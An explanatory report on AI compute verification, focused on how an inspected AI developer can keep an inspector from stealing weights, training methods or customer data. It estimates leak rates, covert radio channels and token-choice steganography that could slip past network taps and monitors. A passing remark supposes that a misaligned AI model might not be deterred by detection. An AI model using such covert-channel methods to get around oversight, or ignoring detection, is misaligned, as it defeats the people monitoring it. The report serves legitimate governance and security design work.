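# How an inspected AI developer can trust its inspector: preventing theft and sabotage in compute verification

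## The two directions of trust in inspecting AI computing

Compute verification means checking what another party runs on its AI chips. Companies train the most capable AI systems on thousands of specialised chips that work together for months. These chips are convenient to inspect because so many of them need buildings and a lot of electricity, which makes them harder to hide than a copied algorithm. The supply is also concentrated. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, estimates that one manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips.

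The *prover* is the party whose computing is inspected, which may be an AI developer, a data-centre operator or a state. The *verifier* is the party that checks the prover's claims. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) take both terms from computer security in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND. In their scheme, the prover can be a government that answers for the private companies on its territory, so the secrets at risk may belong to those companies rather than to the government that signs the agreement.

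Most research in the field is about how the inspector (the verifier) can catch a developer (the prover) that cheats. But a developer that lets inspectors in also has to worry that they or their equipment might steal its training methods, disrupt an expensive training run, or report a violation that never happened.

### Why anyone would inspect AI computing

Treaties are the most demanding case. Baker and colleagues argue that states may refuse to limit their own AI development if they cannot tell whether others are doing the same, because one-sided restraint could leave them at a disadvantage. They imagine, for example, a rule requiring developers to test how much a new model widens access to weapons of mass destruction before deploying it at scale. Diplomacy is well short of this. In November 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions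 made with AI, but neither side has explained how that will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). On 24 November a group of Chinese and Western researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which discusses how the two countries might check such commitments. It describes the available mechanisms as varying in maturity and needing more testing.

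Regulators have more immediate reasons. A US rule of November 2026 requires overseas data centres that serve companies in China, Russia, Iran and Cuba to identify who is using their machines, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). To enforce existing export controls, US Commerce Department agents and Singapore law enforcement have already carried out on-site checks of Megaspeed, a computing provider that US authorities suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Checking what customers compute would go much further than the new rule, which only requires data centres to identify them.

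Verification could also provide ordinary commercial assurance. Customers currently have to trust what an AI company says about its training data. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) suggest in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* that a third party could check such claims, much as Apple checks apps for malicious code before it lists them. Chip sellers might gain too. Baker and colleagues think that if exporters could show how a buyer uses its chips, governments could replace some country-wide sales bans with narrower rules.

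### One inspection from start to finish

Suppose an agreement forbids training large models on certain biological sequence data, and a developer has declared a training run that it says complies. The steps here combine published designs.

The developer first keeps a record of its work, which Choi and colleagues call a training transcript. It contains the training data in the order the model received them, the settings and random seed, and a series of checkpoints. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and developers already save them routinely. Because the developer writes the transcript, the verifier also wants evidence that the developer did not write. One source is a *network tap*, a device that copies or fingerprints the traffic on a link. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues,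 2026) proposes placing taps on all the information-carrying wires between a computing cluster and the outside world. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) instead proposes having the chip's firmware pause at random moments and fingerprint the piece of the model then in memory.

None of these records goes to the verifier yet. The verifier receives *commitments*. A commitment is a short fingerprint that fixes a record in advance without revealing it. Afterwards the prover cannot change the data, but it can open the commitment at chosen positions and prove what stood there, as *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) explains. A simple recipe appears in *IMMACULATE* (2026), a framework for auditing language models:

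c = Hash(m ‖ r)

Here m is the record, r is a random string joined to it, and Hash is a public function that turns an input of any length into a short output. The commitment c is *binding* because nobody knows a practical way to find a different record with the same output. It is also *hiding* because the output gives no usable information about m. Without r, a verifier who suspected that the record was one of a few candidates could hash each of them and look for a match.

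Next the verifier picks some of the committed records at random and challenges the prover to produce them. The prover committed before it knew which ones the verifier would pick, so it cannot falsify only the records that nobody will look at. If a fraction p of the records is false and the verifier checks k of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

In an example from Cankaya and colleagues, 3,200 challenges detect misreporting of 0.1% of records with 96% confidence. The number of challenges needed does not depend on the total number of records, so a bigger data centre does not need more challenges for the same assurance. If 1% of the records were false, about 300 challenges would be enough.

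A 96% chance of being caught would probably deter a prover that is a *covert adversary*, a party willing to cheat only where it expects not to be caught. Shavit, and Choi and colleagues, rely on this idea here, though 96% may sound low for arms control.

The sampled records then go through *replay*, which means running a piece of recorded computation again to see whether it gives the claimed output. For training, the machine doing the replay loads one checkpoint, applies the data that the developer says came next, and compares its result with the following checkpoint. Small hardware-level differences keep two honest runs from matching exactly. Choi and colleagues therefore use a test from earlier work that measures the mismatch against the distance the weights travelled:

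‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ‖ ÷ ½(‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖ + ‖Wᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖) < ε

Wᵢ₋₁ and Wᵢ are the two recorded checkpoints, Ŵᵢ is the replayed one, and ε is the tolerance. Honest developers fail the test if the tolerance is too tight, and forged checkpoints pass if it is too loose. Routinely replaying whole runs is not feasible, because a government that did so would spend as much on computing for audits as all AI developers combined. Choi and colleagues estimate that their own methods, which combine light statistical checks with a little replay, need as little as 1.3% of the original run's computing.

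A successful replay shows that the record is true, but not that the developer obeyed the rule, so a further program searches the authenticated data for the forbidden sequences. In designs that try to protect the prover, the replay and the search both run in an *auditing environment*, an isolated set of machines inside the prover's site, and the verifier learns an agreed result such as pass or fail. The prover's secrets have to enter this environment, so its safety depends on limiting *egress*, the data that leaves a device or site.

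### The forward and the reverse trust problem

The *forward trust problem* is how the verifier can be sure that the prover's evidence is complete and true. Replaying the computation checks whether the evidence is true. Completeness is harder to check, because an honest transcript of one training run does not reveal a second run that the developer never mentioned. Taps help at a known site, but they cannot reveal a data centre that the verifier does not suspect exists. To address this, Shavit proposes keeping track of chips from the factory onwards.

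The *reverse trust problem* is how the prover can be sure that the verifier's people and equipment do nothing beyond the agreed inspection.

Choi and colleagues' formal definition of a valid protocol leaves out this second problem. An honest transcript must pass with probability at least 1 − δ₁, and a forged one must fail with probability at least 1 − δ₂, where both δ's are small. The δ₁ condition protects an honest prover only against bad luck, such as an unusually noisy replay. It assumes that the verifier runs the test as written and reports the outcome. A verifier that copied all the training data to a private disk while running the test would still satisfy the definition.

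The reverse problem remains even if the prover chooses a well-meaning verifier. Such a verifier can still bring in a device that a supplier or another government has tampered with, or employ one bad inspector among many good ones. The prover therefore has to ask what the equipment could do in its building, whatever the verifier intends.

Security engineers use the term *trusted computing base* for the hardware and software that must behave correctly for a security claim to hold. If the claim is "only fingerprints leave this tap", the base includes every part that could send something else, even parts that people don't usually think of as computers. The two parties make different claims, so they have different bases. In the drawings of their gateway, Cankaya and colleagues use one colour for the components the verifier relies on and another for those the prover relies on. They try to design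 the gateway so that the two parties never have to trust the same processor.

The two problems are hard to solve together because they often concern the same device. To satisfy the verifier, a tap has to capture everything that crosses the link, but the prover would rather keep out any device that does so. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, calls this the transparency-security tradeoff, in which states believe that the openness they need to show compliance makes them less secure. The paper describes this tradeoff as the central political obstacle for some agreements.

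### How researchers have treated the prover's side

Choi and colleagues explicitly set the reverse problem aside. They assume that the verifier may see the training data and model weights and will keep them safe, and they leave confidentiality to future work. This is a reasonable way to make progress on forged transcripts, but their results apply to an inspection between rivals only if somebody adds the missing confidentiality protection.

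Shavit had already sketched one form of it a few months earlier. One of his practical requirements is that the system should not carry a high risk of leaking weights, data or training settings. The prover first hands over only fingerprints of its transcript, and later reveals the contents inside a "trusted cluster", a group of chips without outside connections that both parties trust. Inspectors need not enter the data centre, since the prover can remove the storage from a sampled server and ship the rest to a neutral site. But the design assumes such a cluster exists, and Shavit concedes in a footnote that maintaining one may be quite challenging. He also sees an advantage in verifiers keeping some of their tests secret, so that cheats cannot prepare for them. This helps against forged transcripts, but the prover must allow programs it has not read into the place where its secrets are.

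By 2025 confidentiality had become a requirement for verification. Baker and colleagues consider only methods that could be both effective and confidential, and they count any access beyond what the agreed check needs as a leak, even if nothing becomes public. Harack and colleagues deliberately start from pessimistic assumptions. They suppose that militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work and that treaties may have to cover that work, so any acceptable verification plan has to be compatible with secrecy. The UN Scientific Advisory Board defines verification as establishing facts about an AI system without compromising the system's security or proprietary information.

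Cankaya and colleagues turn the condition into a two-sided engineering specification. The prover must not be able to hide significant amounts of information in the monitored traffic, and the verifier must not be able to extract the prover's proprietary information from the device. The prover also needs confirmation that the verifier receives only the fingerprints and that they are correct. A natural standard for the result is that the data centre should be no easier to steal from than it was before the monitoring was installed.

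This requirement is hard to meet. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that many of the technologies they rely on have yet to be built or stress-tested.

### Who the verifier is

How much the prover has to fear depends a good deal on who is inspecting.

Shavit notes that governments can demand records from companies within their borders and punish violations with civil and criminal penalties, so a domestic developer cannot simply decline a regulator's inspection. China's rules on public generative AI services already allow regulators to inspect training data and algorithms, as a China technology analyst explains in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. A regulator probably has less use for a company's training methods than a competitor would, but it may store the secrets of several competitors in one place, where a single breach would expose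 them all.

A third party may be a hired auditor or an international body. The standard model is nuclear inspection, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out on behalf of its member states. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that rivals may struggle to find a third party that all of them trust. If the world had ten million chips, Shavit estimates that catching every training run of about 10²⁵ operations within a month, with 90% probability, would take about 232,000 chip checks a year and about 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. The prover would have to worry about each of them. Inspectors may also have very deep access. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, has proposed outside evaluators who work inside a laboratory with an employee's access while a model is in training. Such evaluators could learn how the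 company trains its models without using a hidden transmitter.

A rival state is the hardest verifier to admit, because it has both a motive to steal and an intelligence service to do it with. Unlike the other verifiers, though, a rival in a reciprocal treaty is also inspected, as the United States and the Soviet Union were when they checked each other's weapons directly. If both sides use the same equipment, a state that demands more intrusive devices for its inspectors abroad must expect the same devices in its own data centres. This gives it a reason to demand less intrusive ones, though that reason is weaker if the state is well behind in AI and has fewer secrets to lose.

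## What an inspector could steal

The most obvious target is the model's weights, because anyone who copies them can run the finished model without paying to train it. An inspection can also expose much more. In Baker and colleagues' scheme, the prover declares its weights, training data, usage data, training code and some intermediate results of its computations. They regard the weights and algorithms as an AI company's core intellectual property.

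### What is worth stealing

Algorithmic secrets are training methods, model architecture and code. A rival that has its own chips may want these more than the weights, since a better training method also improves its future models.

Training data can be expensive to collect and clean. The full collection is huge, but a list of the sources, their proportions and the filters applied to them might fit on a few pages.

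Inspection can increase the number of customer prompts a developer stores, and with them the secrets a thief could take. Under the gateway design of Cankaya and colleagues, the prover has to keep everything that the device fingerprints, including the content of customer traffic, for as long as the agreement requires. A company that would otherwise have deleted those conversations then has an archive that someone could steal. A thief may not even need the text, because the sizes of data packets can reveal information about what users send to a language model. *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs*, by the security technologist Schneier, collects research on this leak. In one attack on open-source systems, an active adversary could recover phone numbers and credit card numbers from messages.

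A site's location and layout matter less to a commercial competitor. Baker and colleagues note that an adversary could hypothetically use declarations about data centres to choose military targets. They don't think this rules out an agreement, since the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

### How the secrets could get out

The first worry is that the verifier's own device could leak data. Cankaya and colleagues suggest placing their gateway just after the point where the data centre decrypts incoming traffic, so the gateway would handle readable text. If someone had tampered with it, it might hide stolen data among the fingerprints it sends to the verifier, or use a *covert channel*, a hidden way to send information, such as a faint radio signal.

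The inspection's permitted output can also carry secrets. If the verifier keeps some of its tests secret, as Shavit recommends, the prover doesn't know what those tests check. Baker and colleagues answer that a test which can only return "pass" or "fail" can extract very little, and add that the program running the tests could block them from reading individual weights. The pass-or-fail limit works well for one verdict, which carries a single bit, but less well if the verifier gets a separate verdict on each sampled record. In that case, 3,200 verdicts could carry up to 3,200 bits, or 400 bytes, and the inspections continue month after month. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working draft for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) by Naci Cankaya, the lead author of the gateway paper, describes another leak of this kind, in which a device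 that breaks down on purpose sends one bit with every fault. Cankaya proposes that the two parties agree on how many faults are normal and treat any more as suspicious.

Inspectors can steal information by memorising what they see. Cankaya suggests the prover could insist on teams of people from different backgrounds who watch one another. That might stop an inspector from pocketing a hard drive, but colleagues can't see what someone has memorised.

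A supplier could have altered the verifier's equipment before the verifier bought it. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey that found no single technique for checking chips for such tampering gives enough assurance against a highly capable attacker. If a chip contains a malicious circuit, nobody can patch the chip after it is installed.

Finally, an outsider could hack the verifier. If the verifier holds only fingerprints, the hacker would learn little from its files. But a hacker who controls the verifier's systems might be able to choose which records to demand and which tests to run, and so misuse the inspection in the same ways a dishonest verifier could.

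### Large and small secrets

One defence is to limit how fast data can leave the verifier's equipment. The time a thief needs is the size of the secret divided by the speed of the leak:

t = S ÷ r

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 8 trillion bits. At 1 kilobit per second, leaking it would take about 250 years. A 1-megabyte archive of code would take 2.2 hours. A 10-kilobyte description of a training method, roughly 1,700 words of plain English, would take 80 seconds.

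| Secret | Size | At 1 bit per second | At 1 kilobit per second | At 1 megabyte per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (a trillion parameters, 8 bits each) | 1 terabyte | 250,000 years | 250 years | 12 days |
| Code archive | 1 megabyte | 93 days | 2.2 hours | 1 second |
| Description of a method | 10 kilobytes | 22 hours | 80 seconds | 0.01 seconds |

So a cap on egress protects weights but not ideas. Even at one bit per second, the whole description would leak within a day. To stretch that to a year, the prover would have to limit the leak to about one bit every six and a half minutes.

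These times are for a perfect channel and a thief who already knows what to send. In practice, noise would slow the transmission, and the malicious device would first have to find the valuable 10 kilobytes among terabytes of other data. A thief could send the weights faster by compressing them, but storing them at 4 bits per parameter instead of 8 would only cut the 250 years to 125, so the weights would still be safe.

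The kilobit figure comes from MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, a survey in which Cankaya asks how well a data centre can be sealed against a cheating prover. It was never meant as a standard for the verifier's equipment. Cankaya finds that sealing a data centre is much cheaper if a few kilobits per second of possible hidden traffic are tolerated. That much leakage may be acceptable when the worry is a prover smuggling out the results of undeclared work. In his later draft, he says that machines controlled by the verifier need a stricter limit where they handle the prover's weights and data, because a leak of even a few bits could matter there. He expects this to be practical because the auditing environment might be as small as three server racks, which are easier to guard than a whole data centre.

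### Whether fear of being caught would stop the verifier

If no limit can hold back a 10-kilobyte secret, the prover has to rely partly on the verifier being too afraid of getting caught to steal it. *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2010) gives the standard account of this kind of cheat. Cryptographers had mostly studied adversaries that follow the rules but try to learn extra things from what they see, and adversaries that will do anything. A covert adversary falls between the two, because it will break any rule but only if it expects to get away with it. Aumann and Lindell think this describes many companies and governments, for which getting caught would be too embarrassing.

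Their guarantee depends on a number ε between 0 and 1, called the *deterrence factor*. If some strategy lets the adversary cheat successfully with probability p, the honest parties must catch it with probability at least ε × p. A cheater may still get the other side's private information, but it runs a known risk of being caught.

Cankaya says that cheating is deterred when the chance of detection times the penalty for being caught is greater than the expected gain. He assumes that both parties are covert adversaries, so this should deter a verifier from stealing as well as a prover from cheating. A verifier caught stealing would lose its access to the site. A private auditor would probably lose its other clients too, and a state in a reciprocal treaty could lose the right to inspect its rival. Cankaya also thinks that deterrence reverses the usual position in computer security, where the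 defender has to stop every attack, because here the attacker has to stay hidden every time.

A thief keeps stolen knowledge even after being caught. Aumann and Lindell give two versions of their definition that differ on this point. In the weaker version, the adversary learns the secret and is then exposed with probability ε, which they compare to letting bank robbers keep the money. In the stronger version, an adversary that is caught learns nothing.

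A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Let G be the value of the secret to the thief, C the cost of being caught and q the probability of being caught. A thief who has to give the secret back is deterred if

qC > (1 − q)G

A thief who keeps it is deterred only if

qC > G

If q is 90%, the first thief stays honest as long as the penalty is more than about 11% of what the secret is worth. The second stays honest only if the penalty is more than about 111%, ten times as much. Even certain detection won't stop the second thief if the secret is worth more than the penalty. That might be the case for a state that expected a stolen method to put it ahead in AI, or that planned to leave the treaty anyway, but it would rarely be the case for an auditor whose business depends on its reputation.

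The prover may also never notice the theft, since it still has its own copy. Random checks are much less useful against theft than against a cheating prover, who has to falsify many records to gain much. A prover that scans for hidden transmissions during a random 1% of all minutes would almost certainly catch a leak that lasted years, but it would miss an 80-second leak about 98% of the time. The prover therefore needs to watch the verifier's equipment continuously. Cankaya's design does this for the official link by giving the prover a copy of everything the device sends out.

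Cankaya acknowledges that an attacker could build a replica of the equipment, practise in secret and use only the attacks that reliably work. He replies that a real attack would still have to get through every layer of defence at once, each time. This is a fair reply if the layers are independent and the replica is incomplete. But a verifier can copy its own device perfectly, so the prover's best protection is probably the layers it builds itself.

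One reader of the draft also doubted that deterrence would work if AI "inspector agents" did the checking, because they would raise so many false alarms that a cheating prover could persuade the verifier to ignore them. Another added that a cheat could keep its violations small enough to pass for noise. This second reader and Cankaya had argued over whether AI computations can be repeated exactly, which affects how often an honest party looks guilty. The reader accepted Cankaya's claim that exact repetition is already normal when a trained model is answering requests, but complained that Cankaya still hadn't dealt with the false alarms. The draft does acknowledge that a mismatch could come from cheating, a software error or a stray cosmic ray, and says the parties should agree in advance on how to investigate.

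A dishonest verifier could blame a leaking device on a fault, the same excuse both readers had imagined a dishonest prover using. Even a prover that is sure of what it saw may not be able to convince anyone else. *Calling out cheaters* (Asharov and Orlandi, 2012) points out that the basic covert model gives the honest party nothing to show a judge. It adds a certificate of cheating that the victim can publish without revealing its own data, and that a liar can't forge to frame an innocent party. *Public Verifiability in the Covert Model (Almost) for Free* (2015) gives the lack of such proof as a reason why covert-security protocols are unusable in many practical settings. However, these certificates cover messages in a cryptographic protocol, so they wouldn't prove that a box in a server room transmitted a radio signal.

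A third reader observed that deterrence assumes an adversary who cares about what happens after being caught, and that a misaligned AI model might not. Deterring the verifier also does very little against some of the routes above. If a hacker breaks into the verifier, or a supplier plants a bad chip, the culprit takes the secret and the verifier loses its access and reputation. The threat of that loss does give the verifier a strong reason to look after its own security.

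### The case for having fewer secrets

The AI Futures Project would deal with much of this by publishing the research. The nonprofit wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, partly by forcing AI companies to be more open, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox, the project's Daniel Kokotajlo says AI companies should publish basically everything about how they train their models. The group calls its overall proposal Plan A, and its *AI 2040 transparency plan* sets out a policy of "Total Research Transparency", under which the public could see almost all algorithms, experiments and training runs straight away.

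The main argument for openness is that governments would regulate AI better if outside experts could examine the evidence, instead of relying on employees of the companies being regulated. Openness would also make it harder for companies and governments to abuse their power. The argument most relevant to the prover's problem is that openness would change incentives. A company's algorithms are its main advantage over competitors, so it races to find better ones. If every discovery immediately became public, companies would have less reason to race, and an inspector would have no reason to steal their algorithms.

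The group also doubts that anyone could keep algorithms secret from the most capable states, because people can often memorise them. It very roughly estimates that about 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under total transparency, about 47% if researchers worked inside a security boundary but could go home, and about 14% if researchers and auditors had to stay on site and couldn't communicate with anyone outside. The group says that it has no security expertise and would like experts to make their own estimates, so these figures mostly reflect its beliefs about how much people would take out in memory.

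The group acknowledges that Plan A has drawbacks. Secret AI projects could use the published algorithms, and the group's main answer is to slow down the discovery of new ones. It also expects the leading AI companies and much of the US executive branch to oppose the plan. The prover would still have many algorithmic secrets to protect during any inspection that begins before such an agreement or under a narrower one.

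Even under Plan A, no human could directly view the model weights, the activations (the numbers a model computes while it runs), some of the datasets or some of the hyperparameters (settings such as how fast the model learns). A cap of about 1 megabyte per second on outgoing data would help to keep them from leaking. At that rate, a thief could send out a terabyte of weights in 12 days, but would have to buy the bandwidth at auction and disguise the weights, because a copy of all outgoing data goes into a public database. The cap does almost nothing to protect hyperparameters, which are small enough to send out in a fraction of a second.

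Companies could serve customers' ordinary requests without keeping any record, but only with models that are behind the frontier. For high-risk work, such as research relevant to engineered pandemics, they would have to log what the AI does, and guards would carry those logs to the research data centres for safety researchers to study.

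## Why trusting the inspector is said to be the easier half

An inspector has plenty of ways to steal, but the verifier may still have the harder job. It has to make sure that nothing forbidden happens anywhere in a huge data centre that somebody else built and runs. The prover only has to make sure that the equipment the verifier brings in does nothing extra. The case for calling the reverse trust problem easier has five premises:

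1. The prover needs assurance about a few devices, while the verifier needs it about a whole site, with perhaps 100,000 accelerators (specialised AI chips, mostly GPUs).
2. Each of those devices can do one fixed task, so its trusted computing base is small.
3. The output of the devices is small and predictable enough for the prover to recompute all of it.
4. The devices sit in the prover's building, under its guard.
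5. Their design holds no trade secret, so the verifier can publish it.

This argument is reconstructed from parts found in several design papers. Harack and colleagues propose "narrow-purpose verification hardware" for data centres. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, argues that a tap can be simple enough to inspect physically if it only collects evidence and leaves the complicated checks to other machines. Cankaya and colleagues say explicitly that the prover can double-check everything their gateway sends to the verifier. They also say that the gateway's specification would be fully open-source, although the explanation that it holds no trade secret is an inference.

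The other two premises are mostly inference. The contrast between a few devices and a whole site comes from comparing Cankaya's cost estimates with the size of the data centres. The designs place the equipment on the prover's site mainly because the cables are there, not to make the prover safer.

### What each side could smuggle out

Forbidden work that a prover secretly runs on its chips is of little use unless the results can leave the site. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* (2026) therefore treats verification as limiting how much information leaves beyond what permitted computations can explain.

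Ordinary answers to customers can carry such information. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at many points several tokens would do almost equally well. Since replay has to tolerate small deviations, a prover can use its choice among the acceptable tokens to spell out a hidden message. Cankaya and colleagues start from earlier research on one open model, in which replay cut this channel to less than 0.5% of its theoretical maximum of about 17 bits per token. That leaves roughly 0.1 bit. For a site with 200,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens per second, the hidden channel is

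200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 bit = 40 million bits per second

At 40 megabits per second, a one-terabyte model would get out in less than three days.

This is a worst case, because it assumes that every GPU is busy answering customers and that the prover controls every answer. Better replay would also shrink the hidden channel. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) reproduces a model's computations exactly without the original type of chip, using software that imitates several kinds of Nvidia GPU. In his work on taps, Cankaya guesses that tight limits on outgoing traffic could cut the hidden channel to around 100 bits per second, though he says the number needs testing against real traffic. If he is right, the verifier's job will be much easier than it would be with a 40-megabit channel.

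The verifier's tap is allowed to send out only a stream of hashes, each 256 bits long however much traffic it covers. The stream can still be large. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that with one hash per token, a site with 100,000 GPUs would produce up to 200 petabytes of hashes a year. That is about 51 gigabits per second, more than a thousand times the capacity of the prover's hidden channel. One hash per hundred tokens would cut the stream a hundredfold. One hash a month would make it negligible, but the verifier would then have to replay a month of work to check it.

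The predictability of the tap's output matters more than its size, because the prover knows what traffic passed through the tap and can compute every hash itself. It would notice if the tap sent anything else. A correct hash leaves nothing unexplained, whereas the prover's own answers leave 0.1 bit per token. A dishonest tap could still send a message through the order or timing of its hashes, which Cankaya would prevent by fixing both in advance.

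Recomputing the hashes doesn't stop every leak, because the verifier can guess what a correct hash stands for. If a hash covers a single token, the verifier has only about 200,000 candidates to try. Cankaya and colleagues deal with this by making each hash cover more text, for example by sending customers ten tokens at a time.

### How many devices the prover has to check

A site needs few devices at its edge. Cankaya estimates that about 150 mid-range FPGAs, chips whose circuits the buyer configures after manufacture, could handle all the traffic entering and leaving a data centre with 200,000 GPUs. With their optical parts, they would cost about $885,000, roughly 0.01% of the data centre's price. He allows for a hundred times more traffic than customers' requests alone would create, so the real number could be lower.

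But the verifier may also want taps inside the site, in case results can get out undetected at the edge. It then has to decide how deep inside to place them. Google's pods can hold more than 9,000 accelerators each, and Cankaya points out that an entire frontier training run could take place inside one pod without crossing a tap placed between pods.

Internal taps raise the count considerably. Cankaya lists the parts needed for each block of 256 GPUs. Scaled up to 200,000 GPUs, his figures imply another 3,100 to 5,500 FPGAs for the storage and computing networks, along with about 250,000 optical splitters. The splitters are less of a worry because they are passive glass with no electronics. The FPGAs are still far fewer than the GPUs, so the verifier has more hardware to worry about than the prover does.

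However, a thief needs only one bad device. Suppose the verifier has hidden one among 150 taps. A prover that picks 15 at random and takes them apart has a 10% chance of finding it. If there are 5,500 taps and the prover still picks 15, the chance is about 0.3%. The prover can check every tap's output, which is much better than sampling but won't reveal a hidden radio transmitter.

### Where the simplicity runs out

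The claim of simplicity is well supported for a plain tap. The tap has to read the outer layers of each data packet and hash the contents, which Cankaya estimates would use less than a quarter of a mid-range FPGA. The tap may not need any software. The German stock exchange already uses dozens of similar devices to record trading traffic, in a business where some traders try to hide what they are doing.

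The gateway that Cankaya and colleagues propose also rewrites parts of packet headers and releases packets on a fixed schedule, to stop the prover from hiding messages in the headers and timing. It keeps a table of open connections so that replies reach the right customer. Each of these jobs adds to the trusted computing base. Similar traffic-cleaning devices have worked at full speed, but they were built for owners who trusted them. The Python simulation by Cankaya and colleagues ran at about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second, and they say the complete setup still needs empirical testing.

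A verifier might also want the tap to sort what it records by answer. A basic tap hashes fixed slices of traffic, and a slice could contain the end of one answer and the start of another. *If you can't trust then verify*, an essay explaining Cankaya's design, notes that detecting these boundaries would take smarter hardware, which would be harder to trust. Instead, the prover lists which slices belong to which answers, and the verifier can check the list later.

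The designs generally keep the tap simple by moving the difficult work elsewhere. In the essay's design, one of the verifier's computers can only calculate hashes, but another can run any analysis on the sampled records. The author thinks the prover can accept this partly because the second computer sees only a small fraction of the traffic. That limit is reassuring for a customer, whose conversation will probably never be sampled, but it does little to protect the model weights, because replaying even one answer requires the whole model.

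Replaying a frontier model also requires powerful processors and complicated software, as the inspected systems do. In his system draft, Cankaya accepts that this part will have a larger trusted computing base and give attackers more to target. He proposes that small, simple devices supervise the powerful hardware, so that neither side has to trust it completely. Baker and colleagues still list the small computing clusters needed for this analysis among the unsolved engineering problems.

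Training is harder still, according to the essay, because replaying a stretch of an ordinary training run could require using the entire data centre for the check. The verifier's system would then be as large as the prover's, but the argument starts from the assumption that it is smaller. Newer training methods let separate groups of machines work alone for long stretches, and the author speculates that a verifier could replay one group's work instead.

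Some proposed rules also depend on what a computation was for. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that AI companies report how much of their computing goes to AI research, safety research and outside customers, and that third-party auditors check the reports. A circuit that calculates hashes can't distinguish a safety experiment from one meant to make a model more capable. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, devote a supplement to how to separate the two. They argue that extra auditing measures could keep the error to about 6%, even if companies had strong reasons to cheat.

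To make this judgement, an auditor needs to know quite a lot about the company's work. Entries in Dean and Larsen's sample database include the user, the model, and the names of programs and datasets. A list like this would show a competitor what the company is researching, even without the underlying code.

The verifier's output also becomes harder to predict. The prover can recompute a verdict if it has the verifier's program and the program always gives the same result for the same input, but not if the verifier keeps the test secret or a human auditor makes the decision. The prover can still see that the auditor sent the word "fail", but it can't tell whether the auditor chose that word honestly.

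### How much leakage each side can tolerate

The two sides also need very different levels of protection. Cankaya gives an example, which he calls somewhat arbitrary, of a prover that wants to smuggle out 0.01% of everything 100,000 GPUs can write. This would take at least 160 kilobits per second, so a verifier worried only about smuggling on that scale could ignore slower channels.

The prover couldn't keep a training method secret if the channel carried 160 kilobits per second, because a 10-kilobyte description of the method would leak in half a second. For the leak to take a year, the prover would have to make the channel about 60 million times slower.

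Radio leaks are a practical example. Cankaya reports that one of the fastest known laboratory methods, which uses a computer's memory as a crude transmitter, sends about 1,000 bits per second at three metres and 100 at seven. He considers such channels negligible for hidden AI work if the site has some basic defences, since sending a single question and answer would take minutes. But the 10-kilobyte description could be sent to a receiver seven metres away in about 13 minutes.

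The verifier can't always be so relaxed, because a prover doing secret research might want to send out only one good idea. Cankaya and colleagues regard a lot of hidden computing combined with a very small message as the main risk left at their gateway. But the research also uses chips, so the verifier has another chance to catch it by checking whether the declared work accounts for all of them. A malicious device that copies a short file uses almost no computing power, so the prover has no similar clue to look for.

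### The prover's guards and the verifier's seals

Having the equipment in its own building helps the prover, which can put the machines in a shielded room, control who goes near them and stop anyone from carrying out a hard drive. The verifier would find it much harder to take the same precautions with a whole data centre it doesn't own.

But the verifier also has to protect its equipment from the prover. Each tap signs its hashes with a secret key, and a prover that extracted the key could sign false hashes. Cankaya's list therefore includes protections for both sides: tamper-evident enclosures and cameras for the verifier, and published designs and the right to take hardware apart for the prover.

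These protections conflict. The prover can't open a working tap without breaking its seal, which would leave the verifier little reason to trust it. The prover can take apart spares or retired taps, but must then assume that the ones still running are the same. Cankaya recognises that a verifier could add a counterfeit to the inspected taps before installation, and suggests keeping them under surveillance all the way to the site.

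Machines that examine the prover's secrets need even tighter protection against both sides. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, a report on a verification workshop, names two key challenges: moving confidential information into the verification facility, and preventing either side from getting physical access to sensitive parts.

### Which equipment the argument covers

The argument works well for taps at the edge of a site, but it is much weaker for the machines that replay the prover's work, and weaker still where someone has to judge what the work was for. The second case is a problem for the prover because the replay machines are the ones that receive its model weights.

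| Premise | Taps at the edge | Replay machines | Judging what work was for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few devices | Yes, about 150 for 200,000 GPUs | A few racks for customers' requests, but possibly a whole data centre for training | The number of devices matters less, because auditors also learn secrets |
| One fixed task | Yes for a plain tap, less so for a gateway that rewrites traffic | No | No |
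| Output the prover can recompute | Yes, every hash | Yes, if the prover has the program and replay is exact | Not if the test is secret or a person decides |
| Under the prover's guard | Yes, but the verifier's seals limit inspection | Only jointly with the verifier | Guards can't stop auditors from remembering what they saw |

The remaining premise is that the verifier can publish its design. This could hold for the replay machines as well as the taps, unless the verifier insists on keeping some of its tests secret.

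## What publishing the inspector's design does and does not prove

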